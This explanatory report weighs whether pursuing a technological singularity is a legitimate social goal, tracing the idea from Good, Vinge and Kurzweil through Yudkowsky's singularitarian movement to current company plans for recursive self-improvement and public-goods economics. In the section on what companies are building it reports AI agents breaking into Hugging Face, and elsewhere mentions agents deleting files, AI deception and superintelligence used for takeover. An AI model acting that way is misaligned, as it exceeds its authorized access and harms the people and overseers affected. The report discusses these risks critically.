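# Whether pursuing a technological singularity is a legitimate social goal

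## What is a technological singularity, and who is trying to bring one about?

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which smarter-than-human intelligence drives change beyond human prediction or control. The word comes from mathematics and physics, where a singularity is a point where the ordinary equations stop giving usable answers. For decades, the idea was discussed mainly by a few mathematicians and science-fiction writers. Since about 2000, a small movement, the singularitarians, has argued that people should deliberately bring a singularity about for everyone's benefit. Several of the largest AI companies now say openly that they are working toward superintelligence. Whether a singularity is a legitimate social goal, as public health and basic science are, depends first on what the word means and what the companies are actually pursuing.

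Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at nearly all mental work. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every mental domain. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI systems, so capability rises faster and faster. AI companies usually call this recursive self-improvement (RSI). AGI could exist for years without leading to a singularity. Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* notes that experts have not agreed on a technical threshold for superintelligence.

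### The first statements

The British statistician I. J. Good supplied the central argument. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) begins, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. This condition is an early statement of what researchers now call alignment, which means making an AI system's aims and conduct fit what people want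 of it.

The argument explains how a loop could start but leaves open whether it would keep growing, since each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), a group that works on the risks of advanced AI, used the analogy of a nuclear chain reaction to state the missing premise, that each improvement must trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If each leads to an average of 0.9 others, the process dies out after ten improvements in all, including the first, while at an average of 1.1 the fiftieth round alone brings more than a hundred.

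There may also be more than one loop. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes three, in which AI improves software, chip technology or chip production. Software has the shortest delays, because each round needs only a newly trained model, while chip production has the longest, because it needs new factories. A software loop too weak to cause runaway progress by itself might still do so, though more slowly, once AI was also improving the chips.

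Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, popularized the term "singularity." *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993), a paper for a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center, describes it as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules." Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030. It might come through AI, large computer networks, very close links between people and computers, or biological improvement of the brain. Vinge argued by analogy with the difference between people and other animals. Animals adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection, while people can solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can try things out in their heads first. A mind that ran such trials at far higher speed would differ from people as much as people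 differ from other animals.

The mathematician John von Neumann had already spoken in the 1950s of an approaching singularity in human history, though Vinge thought von Neumann meant ordinary progress. Vinge also thought that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequence of his idea. In Vinge's view, a machine of the kind Good described would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits, and human extinction was one possible outcome.

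The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized a hopeful version of the idea. In *The Six Epochs*, the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) defined the singularity as a future period in which technological change is so fast and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. In his model, the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. (Ten decades at 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 1,024 times that rate add up to 20,460 years.) Growth would stay finite, but it would look vertical to people who had not enhanced themselves. Kurzweil expected most of the change to happen within humanity, as people merged with their technology and gained power over their own mortality. Vinge and Kurzweil thus use the same word for futures that a person might rank very differently, since Vinge's may have no people in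 it and Kurzweil's has people changed almost past recognition.

### Three meanings under one word

Yudkowsky's 2007 essay sorted these ideas into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong one.

| Meaning | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming | Progress follows smooth curves, so forecasters can date the arrival of AI and other technologies fairly precisely |
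| Event horizon (Vinge) | Minds smarter than human ones would make a future different in kind | Nobody can predict anything about that future |
| Intelligence explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | Smarter minds can use their intelligence to make still smarter minds | The loop runs away and produces superintelligence before it meets physical limits |

Yudkowsky observed that the core claims support one another but the strong claims tend to contradict one another. Extending today's curve to 2099 means predicting what minds far above human level will do, which the strong event-horizon claim rules out. It also assumes that the familiar pace will continue, which the strong explosion claim rules out because research would by then run at the speed of transistors instead of neurons. An advocate therefore cannot combine Kurzweil's confident date, Vinge's total break and Good's runaway into one forecast.

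Of the three ideas that "singularity" can refer to, an intelligence explosion is the one that can serve as a goal, because engineers can set out to start it. Accelerating change is a trend across thousands of separate inventions, and no single organization has to aim at it. An event horizon is a limit on what people can know, which hardly anyone would seek for its own sake. It does create a difficulty for anyone who pursues an intelligence explosion, because if people could know nothing at all about life afterward, they could give no reason for wanting it.

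The strong claim probably goes too far. The usual example is Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. To predict its moves, a person would have to play as well as it does. But a weak player who can't predict any of its moves can still predict that it will win, because the player knows it is built to win. Similarly, people might be able to predict the broad character of a world with superintelligence if they knew the superintelligence's aims and had good reason to think those aims would last. A defense of pursuing a singularity has to rest on that knowledge, and therefore on alignment.

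### Expecting, preparing, pursuing

Expecting a singularity, wanting one, and working to bring one about are easy to confuse. Kurzweil used "singularitarian" in roughly the first sense, for someone who understands the singularity and has reflected on what it means for his or her own life. Yudkowsky had used the word more strictly in 2000, for people who think a singularity is desirable and work to bring it about.

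A person can also prepare for a singularity. Vinge held that competition made the event unavoidable if it was possible at all, since any country that banned a useful advance would only ensure that someone else got it first. He thought people could still shape the starting conditions, just as a small push can set off an avalanche, but admitted that the right push might be hard to identify. A person can pursue a singularity too, as Good urges in his opening sentence.

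This report is only about pursuing a singularity, rather than expecting or preparing for one, because building one exposes other people to whatever follows. A mistaken forecast embarrasses the forecaster, and needless preparation wastes some money. Preparation and pursuit can overlap, as when Vinge recommended research on linking people with computers partly because it seemed an easier way to move the world toward the singularity. A company may also describe its work as preparation for something rivals would build anyway. But an organization that trains ever more capable systems and uses them to build their successors is pursuing an intelligence explosion, or a large part of one, whatever its reasons.

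### What the companies say they are building

As of December 2026, AI agents can complete research and software tasks that would take a skilled person several days, though they often need human guidance. They have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which was one of the most famous open questions in mathematics. They have also caused serious incidents. In July, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

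Days after that break-in, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared that the singularity had arrived, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund in October that it had begun in 2026. These remarks use the word loosely, since people still set the direction of AI research and can still stop it, and the companies' plans are better evidence than their slogans that they are pursuing a singularity.

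OpenAI has the most explicit plan. Its September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), sets the goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028 that would work under human supervision on both deep learning and alignment. The company says it has already reached an earlier target, an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under direction. By mid-August, its research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. But OpenAI also says in the report that these gains do not mean it should necessarily pursue rapid recursive self-improvement (RSI), and that the decision must depend on human control and informed democratic choice. It concedes that it does not yet know how to reach full RSI safely. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned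 of the risks and hoped for a slowdown.

In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) gives OpenAI's mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and contrasts a future in which a handful of companies control superintelligence with one in which power is spread among people. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* repeats the promise and adds that governments and individuals should not hold concentrated power either. On November 30, OpenAI added a limit to the goal itself in *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI but also calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

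In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicts that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, speed up economic growth and revive democracy. He argues that holding back would deprive humanity of these benefits or leave AI to authoritarian powers, but that building too fast would be reckless. He therefore wants the industry to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. In a sequel two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the odds of disaster depend on what developers and governments do, so how AI is built matters as well as whether it is built.

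Anthropic has acted on this to some degree. According to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026), it moved the start of training for that model from November to January and now waits 14 days before using a new model to help improve later ones. The waiting period slows development, but it also shows that Anthropic uses its models to build their successors.

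Google's leaders have talked more about speed than about purpose. According to *2027*, by the newsletter writer therandomarchivist, Google cofounder Sergey Brin said in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill." Two weeks later its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI was already speeding up Google's training and releases, and that RSI would speed them up further over the next twelve months. But according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Demis Hassabis, who leads the company's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, has supported Amodei's call for a slower pace, as have Altman and Elon Musk.

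Meta's Mark Zuckerberg defines superintelligence as AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way, and the company's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote in November that "Superintelligence is arriving." According to Outlook India, Meta envisions using it to develop new medicines, speed up engineering and science, personalize education, and provide agents that help individuals build their own software.

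These statements come from companies with a lot of money at stake. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public and has put its potential market at more than $30 trillion. The statements are good evidence of what the companies are trying to build, but weaker evidence of why. A profit motive does not by itself make a goal illegitimate, since vaccine makers profit too. But a company that claims to act for all of humanity invites others to judge its aim as a social goal, meaning one pursued for the benefit of people in general. It cannot then defend that aim by citing a private business's freedom to make what it likes.

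A singularity, by definition, escapes human prediction or control, but OpenAI and Anthropic both say they want to keep control. Strictly speaking, they are seeking an intelligence explosion, or something close to one, without the loss of prediction or control that would make it a singularity. Much of the case against the pursuit weakens if this is possible, but if it isn't, they are pursuing a singularity whether or not they want one.

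### Three tests of legitimacy

In this report, a goal is legitimate if it passes three tests: the end is worth having, the risks and costs are proportionate to it, and the people who pursue it have the standing to decide. A goal must pass each test separately, and being legal or popular is not enough.

An action can pass some of these tests and fail others. A surgeon who removes a harmless mole by a dangerous operation may have a willing patient and a reasonable end, but the risk is far out of proportion to the benefit. A researcher who secretly gives a town a safe and effective vaccine has a good end and takes little risk, but the townspeople never agreed. A city that votes by a fair procedure for an expensive and useless monument has the standing to build it, but the end is not worth having. The tests also affect one another. A patient's consent can make a dangerous operation acceptable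 when the illness is grave, and a greater benefit can justify a greater risk. But a patient's consent covers only the patient, and the risks of superintelligence would fall on people who never agreed to them.

The dispute over Amodei's proposal depends on the same distinction. A slower pace is relevant to the second test because it gives safety work time to catch up. Karpf agrees that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, but objects to the head of a leading AI company having so much say over the pace. That objection would stand even if Amodei were right about every risk. Altman accepts the principle behind it, writing that key decisions about AI should come from democratic processes and not from AI laboratories alone, though the laboratories are currently deciding what to train next.

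## How does a social cause differ from a hobby or a fantasy?

The idea that people should bring about a singularity for everyone's benefit is older than OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The word "singularitarian" dates from 1991 and at first meant someone who believed in the concept of a singularity. Around 2000, Yudkowsky, then about 20, turned the belief into a program of action.

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) proposed starting an intelligence explosion with a "seed AI," a program that would begin less intelligent than a person but could redesign itself. He set a deadline of 2010, and preferably 2005. He thought that nanotechnology, or molecular-scale engineering, would soon make possible a war that could end life on Earth, and that a superintelligence had to come first. The plan covered programming languages, open-source development, publicity and fundraising, and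 called for a nonprofit that could take tax-deductible donations. In July 2000, Yudkowsky and the entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins founded one, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence.

The institute's website soon carried an appeal for supporters, *Why Work Toward the Singularity?* In passages that a reader quoted on Fight Aging!'s *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, the institute said its mission was "to accelerate the arrival of the Singularity in order to hasten its human benefits" and hoped for a movement about as large as environmentalism or the civil rights movement. In a longer extract in Technology Liberation Front's *Singularity Summit 09* (2009), the institute admitted that it could not speak even for its own donors, but guessed that many of them hoped to "win a victory for humanity." As a lower limit on the benefits, it argued that if people can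 see how more or faster human-like thinking would solve a problem, a smarter mind can probably solve it too.

The same people writing the same software could be pursuing a hobby, a fantasy or a social cause. People pursue a hobby for their own enjoyment and needn't justify it to others as long as it affects only themselves. A fantasy appeals to people whether or not it could come true. Supporters of a social cause ask others for things like money, political support or acceptance of a risk, and justify the request by the good it will do for people in general. The singularitarians asked for money and support, and their success would have affected everyone, so they needed to justify their goal with more than enthusiasm.

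### The Singularitarian Principles

*The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000, revised 2001) describes what the new cause expected of its members. Four of its nine principles define a singularitarian. The other five describe what most members believed, and a member could reject any of them.

Under Activism, a member must work for a singularity as well as believe in one. Yudkowsky graded this commitment at 25% for helping when a chance comes up, 50% for looking for chances, and 80% for planning and creating them.

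Ultratechnology requires members to treat the singularity as a natural event that people cause with technology. Yudkowsky wrote that pressing a button is technology and chanting a spell is magic. He also excluded destiny, since nobody needs to work for something that will happen anyway. Members could have religious motives but were not to let them affect the engineering. He added that anyone whose real goal was to bring about Armageddon should call himself an Armageddonist.

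Globalism rules out a private singularity. Yudkowsky gives the example of a woman who wants to be the first person to upload her mind into a computer because she expects that person to gain everything and leave everyone else behind. She is pursuing a singularity, but she is not a singularitarian, just as someone who wants liberty only for himself is not a libertarian. This principle comes closest to making the singularity a social goal, but it only requires a member to share humanity's fate, whatever that may be. A member may even expect superintelligence to exterminate humanity, provided she expects to die too. Sharing other people's fate doesn't show that pursuing a singularity is for their good or that they agreed to it.

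The claimed benefits appear in the descriptive principles. Apotheosis is the hope of endless life and growth for every human being. Yudkowsky wrote that 150,000 people die every day, and that he was working to end death, poverty, cruelty and every other evil permanently, though he called this a hope and not a promise. Under Solidarity, he argued that humanity's best chance of survival was to create a singularity as fast as possible, because somebody would sooner or later build either a superintelligence or a superweapon. He also wrote that even if superintelligence were certain to kill everyone, building it might still be a goal that all of humanity could share, because dying in the creation of something better seemed less pointless than dying of old age. Few people outside the movement would accept that goal for themselves.

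Yudkowsky also wrote that the singularity belongs to humanity. But under his principle of Independence, pursuing it is a personal goal that needs no permission from other members of the movement. If every other singularitarian died in an accident, the last one would carry on alone. This passage concerns fellow members, but Yudkowsky gave the public no more say. He denied that any organization has real moral force. In *The Plan to Singularity*, he wanted supporters to be ready to fight regulation of AI, or to evade it if it passed. He had dropped a scheme to run the final program across the internet largely because the public or the government might oppose it. In his ideal case, politicians would not interfere, and the owners of supercomputers would either believe in the project or look the other way.

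Acting for people without asking them is sometimes defensible. A trustee manages a child's money without the child's consent, but a court can examine the accounts and remove the trustee. The early singularitarians proposed to act on humanity's behalf without any similar body that could review their work or remove them.

The last principle, Nonsuppression, opposes bans on developing technology, even technology that a member thinks is dangerous. Yudkowsky argued, partly from humility, that people can't know enough about the future to suppress a technology wisely, and that ends can't justify means when the ends are so often never achieved or prove worthless to the people they were supposed to help. That is also a good argument against launching a superintelligence, whose effects would be at least as hard to foresee as those of a ban and much harder to reverse.

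### Religion, escapism and missing values

The science journalist John Horgan, in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, described the singularity as an "escapist, pseudoscientific" fantasy that distracts people from climate change, war and inequality. In Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*, he called the 2008 Singularity Summit, an annual conference, "a revival meeting for the faithful."

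The computer scientist Jaron Lanier made a similar charge in a *New York Times* op-ed, excerpted in The Frailest Thing's *Jaron Lanier on the Religion of Singularity* (2010). Lanier thought that engineers fear death as much as anyone else, and that some of them had answered that fear with a story about an all-powerful AI that might preserve people forever as software. He called the result "a new religion, expressed through an engineering culture." According to The Frailest Thing's *Jaron Lanier Wants to Secularize AI*, he closed by advising technologists to keep religious ideas out of their work. Yudkowsky had asked for nearly the same thing ten years earlier in his principle of Ultratechnology. The Singularity Institute took the op-ed as a compliment. Its president, Michael Vassar, opened the institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) by quoting Lanier's remark that these ideas were "guiding principles,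 not just amusements" for many influential technologists, but he omitted Lanier's description of them as a new religion.

Yudkowsky replied in the interview with Horgan that nobody can forecast facts by psychoanalyzing the people who believe in them. An observation is evidence for a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Some people will be drawn to escapist ideas whether or not an AI can improve itself without limit, so their escapism is almost no evidence either way. He said that a person who wants to know whether there are goblins in the closet should open the door and look, however foolish a belief in goblins may be. The philosopher John Messerly (2016) argued in *Is The Singularity A Religious Doctrine?* that things people want to be true sometimes turn out to be true.

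Both are right that a belief can resemble religion without being false. But Yudkowsky's reasoning also works against the movement. If people who long for transcendence would believe in a singularity whether or not one was coming, their conviction is not evidence for it, and outsiders should look at the technical arguments instead.

Longing can also distort how people act on a true belief. In *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?*, James Hughes (2007), a sociologist who himself expected superhuman AI, told the Singularity Summit that he often saw singularitarians admit that the outcome might be a catastrophe and then insist on going full speed ahead. In his comparison, someone who fears nuclear war and works for arms control and diplomacy is dealing with a real danger, while someone who trusts "three guys in their shorts in some AI computer lab" to solve all the world's problems is engaged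 in magical thinking. On this view, a cause differs from a fantasy in how people act, so people who hold the same belief about AI may be pursuing either one.

Ugar (2025), in *On the “bullshit” of the intelligent explosion and singularity discourse*, argues that singularity discourse draws ethicists away from present harms such as algorithmic bias and discrimination. This argument is about priorities, like the one charity evaluators had with the Singularity Institute, and it could succeed even if superintelligence were certain to arrive. Fantasy is a separate charge, and it was easier to make when only a few volunteers held the aim. OpenAI's plan for an automated AI researcher is not a fantasy, though it may fail or do harm.

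Critics could also reject the whole concept of a singularity as nonsense, on the ground that neither its literal nor its metaphorical meaning holds up. Literal, mathematical singularities, such as that of 1/*x* at *x* = 0, probably never occur in nature. As a metaphor for a vast technological transformation, the idea relies on charts of exponential growth, but growth that will eventually level off looks the same at first. When an S-shaped (logistic) curve has reached 1% of its ceiling, it is still only 1% below the exponential curve it began by following, so early data can't show which of the two the world is on.

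This trilemma is a fair objection to predicting the date of the singularity by extending a trend line. It is a weaker objection to the idea of an intelligence explosion, which requires only that AI improve itself rapidly to far beyond human ability before progress levels off. Dropping the word "singularity" would not settle whether anyone should build such a system. Yudkowsky told Horgan that he had stopped using the word because people had given it too many incompatible meanings, but he kept working on the problem.

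Some of the criticism came from people who welcomed a posthuman future. Ted Chu, a former chief economist at General Motors, wrote in *What Is the Singularity?* (2014) that he had never seen a good argument for making the singularity a focus of effort, because the concept contains no positive values. He compared technology to a weapon and said that people need a flag more. He is right that the concept alone leaves open whether anyone should want a singularity, and Yudkowsky tried to supply the missing values with Apotheosis. But the purpose also has to be a good one. Chu rejected the aim of maximizing human happiness and thought that humanity should complete a transitional role in cosmic evolution. The people replaced by the singularity would hardly recognize that purpose as being for their benefit.

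*The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, argues that a group of overlapping movements inherited ideas from twentieth-century eugenics and now drives the race to build AGI. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, which mostly hope to transform humanity through technology or to protect its long-term future. Gebru and Torres argue that the race already harms people through exploited labor, biased systems and concentrated power. They would have engineers build systems for limited, well-defined tasks, because nobody can properly test a machine that is supposed to do everything.

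Part of this ancestry is beyond dispute, since Yudkowsky himself traced singularitarianism to transhumanism and extropianism. But he also said of the movement's libertarian roots that an intellectual heritage isn't an argument, and a discreditable heritage isn't one either. The label also groups people who want to build superintelligence as fast as possible with people who want governments to ban it. Gebru and Torres make a stronger case when they ask who gains from the race, who loses and how anyone could test the product, because the answers don't depend on where the ideas came from.

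### Four marks of a social cause

These disputes suggest four working criteria for telling a social cause from a hobby or a fantasy. The supporters of a social cause make claims that other people can check. The cause offers benefits to people who take no part in it. Its supporters answer to outsiders, who can question and, if necessary, restrain them. They are also ready to stop if the evidence goes against them.

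The futurist Mike Treder set similar conditions for a worthwhile discussion of the singularity. He asked futurists to be skeptical of unsupported claims, resist rule by technical experts, admit their limits and treat relieving present suffering as at least as important as future technology.

A vaccination campaign normally has all four marks. Doctors can count the cases, and unvaccinated people also catch the disease less often. Health officials and legislators can question those in charge. In 2017 the Philippines suspended a dengue vaccination program for schoolchildren after the manufacturer found that the vaccine could make dengue worse in people who had never had the disease. A cause can have all four marks and still be a bad idea, so the marks do not replace the three tests of legitimacy. But if a project lacks them, outsiders can do little to find out whether it passes those tests.

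A hobbyist who builds AI for fun may have none of the marks of a social cause, and that is not a fault. Someone who spends weekends on a small chess program promises nothing, answers to nobody and stops when it gets boring. But if the same person, still for fun, sets a program to improving itself and there is a real chance that the process will get out of control, the hobby endangers other people. The neighbors then have as much right to object as they would if the hobby were making explosives.

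The early movement resembled a hobby in some ways. Yudkowsky joked that every true hacker wants to code an AI and save the world. To illustrate Independence, he imagined that Alice pays for Bob's plan and Bob hires Carol to write the program. In his example, none of them owes the others gratitude or obedience, because each is using the others to reach a personal goal. These terms would be reasonable for a club with a shared workshop, but they are poor ones for a group whose success would change everyone's life.

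The movement had a mixed record of making checkable claims. It had named a technology and a date, and anyone could see in 2010 that no seed AI had transformed the world. Yudkowsky also gave Horgan an example of evidence bearing on the central claim. If people could not push AI past their own level, further work on chess programs should have brought smaller and smaller gains once the programs outplayed people, but the gains did not shrink. The benefits were harder to check. An argument from lower limits can at least begin with a particular disease or shortage, but the institute also held that nobody could set an upper limit on what superintelligence might do, and no result could count against such an open promise.

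The movement did best at offering benefits to outsiders. Globalism ruled out a singularity for members only, and Apotheosis offered everyone the same future, though the movement's willingness to contemplate universal extinction as a shared goal counts against it. It clearly failed to be answerable to outsiders, because it planned to evade laws and hoped the public would not notice.

Its readiness to stop was hard to judge in 2000. A member who would carry on after all the others had died does not sound ready to give up. But Yudkowsky also promised never to excuse cloudy thinking just because it served the cause, and by 2001 he had changed his mind about an important belief, that a superintelligent mind would also be supremely ethical. He now thought matters were more complicated and had begun to work on "Friendly AI," an early name for what became alignment research.

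### The institute that changed its mind

The institute's public appeals changed more slowly than its thinking. In the 2006 discussion on Fight Aging!, a commenter named Kip asked why its members spent so much effort on hastening a singularity that many of them thought more likely to go badly than well. Tyler Emerson, who ran the institute, replied that Kip had misunderstood, and that the institute intended to find out whether Friendly AI was possible and to build it only if the research gave good reason to expect success. Kip then quoted the institute's website, where the call to accelerate the singularity had no such condition. Emerson conceded that some of the site was four or five years out of date.

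The condition Emerson described is the simplest form of the fourth mark, but people outside the institute couldn't hold it to a condition it hadn't published. By 2011 the Singularity Institute's published mission reflected that condition. The mission was "to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society," and the institute listed safety first among its values. It also planned to publish audited accounts and a whistleblower policy, and to have five independent board members. These measures would have made it more answerable to its donors, but would have given no say to the billions of people whose lives, by its own account, the technology might affect.

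In 2013 the institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A few years later, Yudkowsky told Horgan that good outcomes would not come by default and would take hard work that the most important players might have no immediate reason to do. MIRI worked on the technical problem for about two decades without solving it, while AI companies built increasingly capable systems. In 2023 Yudkowsky called for a worldwide halt to large AI training runs. In 2024 MIRI adopted the objective of persuading the major powers to shut down frontier AI development. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, made the case to the general public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

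Yudkowsky, the movement's founder, thus came to reject Nonsuppression. He had once planned to evade regulation, but his organization, MIRI, now asks governments for the strictest regulation of all. The reversal is good evidence that singularitarians could give up their goal, since Yudkowsky had staked his career and reputation on it. It also counts against the view that the whole movement was wishful thinking, because wishful thinkers seldom argue themselves out of the future they hope for. A skeptic can reply that Yudkowsky only exchanged one apocalyptic story for another. The reversal also does not prove that superintelligence is a bad goal. MIRI changed course mainly because of arguments about what future systems would do, and its members could be as wrong now as they believe they were in 2000.

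By then other people had taken up the goal. *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025) reports that Yudkowsky strongly influenced the financier Peter Thiel's early AI investments, inspired one of DeepMind's cofounders and helped connect the company with Thiel. MIRI could abandon its own pursuit of a singularity, but it could not stop the laboratories its founder had helped to start.

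## Would a singularity be a public good?

Singularitarians and AI companies have both promised benefits to people who take no part in the work. Lighthouses and vaccination campaigns also bring such benefits, and economists have a theory of why governments should pay for them. If a singularity were the same kind of good, its builders could ask for public money on the same grounds.

### Why governments pay for some things

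The economist Paul Samuelson gave the theory of public goods its modern form in *The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure* (1954). He studied goods that are non-rival, meaning that one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else. Later economists added the condition that public goods are also non-excludable, meaning that nobody can keep others from enjoying them. A lighthouse beam meets both conditions, since any ship can steer by it, whether or not its owner has paid, and one ship's use leaves no less light for the next. Bread meets neither condition, and a film on a subscription service meets only the first, since the service can shut out people who don't pay.

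The term "public good" is narrower than it sounds. School meals may be very good for the public, but two children can't eat the same lunch, so the meals are private goods that a government has chosen to provide.

Samuelson's rule is to compare the cost of a public good with the sum of what it is worth to everyone. Suppose a flood siren costs $20,000 and each of a town's 1,000 households values it at $50. The siren is worth $50,000 to the town, but no household would buy it alone, and each does best by letting the others pay, which economists call free riding. If enough households do this, the town has no siren. A tax of $20 per household would pay for the siren and leave each one $30 better off. This argument for the tax works only if the siren is worth more than it costs and nobody would build it otherwise.

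No government can tax the whole world, so public goods whose benefits cross borders are harder to supply. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett sorts them by how much cooperation they need. A "single best effort," such as deflecting an asteroid, needs only one capable country. In a review of the book, Anomaly (2009) observes that such a country often gains enough to act alone, though it would still prefer that someone else paid. A "weakest link" good depends on the country that does least. While smallpox circulated anywhere, every other country had to guard against it, so eliminating the last natural cases, in Somalia in 1977, was as important as eliminating the earlier ones. Slowing climate change is an "aggregate effort," which depends on the total contribution, so small countries can stay out without ruining the result.

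Anomaly also thinks that Barrett stretched the idea too far by applying it to bans on therapeutic cloning and genetic enhancement. The theory is useful because it deals with outcomes that people of nearly any moral outlook want, rather than outcomes that are desirable according to a particular moral theory. This makes it hard to call a singularity as a whole a public good, because although almost everyone wants a cure for cancer, many people don't want humanity to merge with its machines.

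### What a singularity would produce

A singularity would have several products, and they differ in who could use them and who could be shut out.

| Product | Does one person's share reduce another's? | Can someone shut others out? | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published knowledge, such as the recipe for a cure | No | No, once it is public and free of patents | Public good |
| Access to computing power | Yes, because a busy chip can't serve another user | Yes | Private good |
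| Control of the system | Yes, because rivals can't all have the last word | Yes | Private good, and a source of power over others |
| Risk of catastrophe | No, because one person's danger doesn't lessen another's | No, because nobody can opt out | Public bad |

The discoveries a superintelligence could make are a real argument for pursuing a singularity, because a proof or a drug formula costs almost nothing to copy and people could use it for centuries. But the superintelligence's owner could keep the discoveries secret, and even if a drug formula were public, patients would still have to buy the pills.

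People can be excluded from using an AI system even when its owner is generous. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, points out that a government hosting the leading company might restrict sales of AI to other countries, or keep the best systems from its own citizens. Releasing a system for anyone to run would bring it closer to a public good, though users would still need computers. According to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026), openness widens access but also creates more opportunities for misuse and makes it less clear who is accountable.

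Of everything a singularity might produce, control would be the hardest to share. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that whoever controls superintelligence might use it to take over, even if the system does exactly what its owner wants. Alignment would not remove this danger and might make it worse by giving the owner a more dependable tool.

In *Whose Singularity?*, Davis (2021) describes the singularity as a corporate project and complains that Kurzweil, Brin and Thiel never say who would be allowed to share in its promised immortality. Yudkowsky had said in 2000 that everyone would. But someone who promises to share something can still withhold it. The owner of a superintelligence could cut off a customer or a country at any time, whereas a lighthouse keeper can't withhold the light from just one ship.

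### The good that nobody is racing to supply

The siren needed a tax because nobody would have built it otherwise. Several companies are already racing to build superintelligence with private money, so the usual argument for a subsidy is much weaker. In Barrett's terms, building the first superintelligence is a "single best effort" good, since one laboratory's success would be enough. Avoiding a catastrophe is a "weakest link" good, because one careless laboratory could cause one however careful the others are.

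Caution therefore better fits the description of an undersupplied good. A laboratory that delays a dangerous system protects billions of people who pay it nothing, and it may lose customers to a rival that doesn't wait. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that companies may invest too little in preventing harm because many of the harms fall on third parties, and that competition can penalize more careful firms. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) treats being well prepared for failures as a public good. Many people benefit, but companies bear the costs of slowing development, limiting how people use their systems, or keeping emergency capacity in reserve, so each company would rather leave those costs to the others.

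Companies have some reason to be careful, since a company whose AI agent deletes customers' files will lose customers. The market is much worse at preventing harm to people who aren't customers, and worst at preventing a disaster so large that no company could pay for the damage.

Safety research has a similar problem. Once a laboratory publishes a better way to detect deception in an AI system, its competitors can use it without having paid for the experiments. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that these spillovers, along with high initial costs, probably leave exploratory safety research undersupplied. It calls public grants essential and suggests that compulsory insurance could also help. If AI companies had to insure one another through a jointly owned insurer, they would in effect share the cost of research that none of them wants to fund alone.

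### Do small profits justify a subsidy?

A defender of subsidies can reply that a race doesn't prove companies are doing enough. Inventors usually keep very little of the value they create. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004) summarizes an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators in American business after the Second World War captured about 2.2% of the total gain to society. They initially captured about 7%, but competition and expiring patents reduced their extra profits by a fifth each year. If AI follows the same pattern, a company that earns $100 billion from a new system would create about $4.5 trillion in value for society, nearly all of which would go to other people.

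This is a good reason to think that the public would share in the benefits even if the companies were purely selfish, but a weaker reason to subsidize them. A small share of the gain discourages an inventor only if it is too small to pay for the invention, and investors clearly expect it to be large enough. AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership* (2026) put Anthropic's recent valuation at $965 billion. Investors may be wrong. Nordhaus calculated that the rise in technology shares in the late 1990s would have made sense if the firms could keep about 90% of the value they created. At his own estimate of what innovators keep, the firms' value would have risen by about $400 billion instead of $6 trillion. But investors who overestimate future profits still fund the race, at least until the money runs out.

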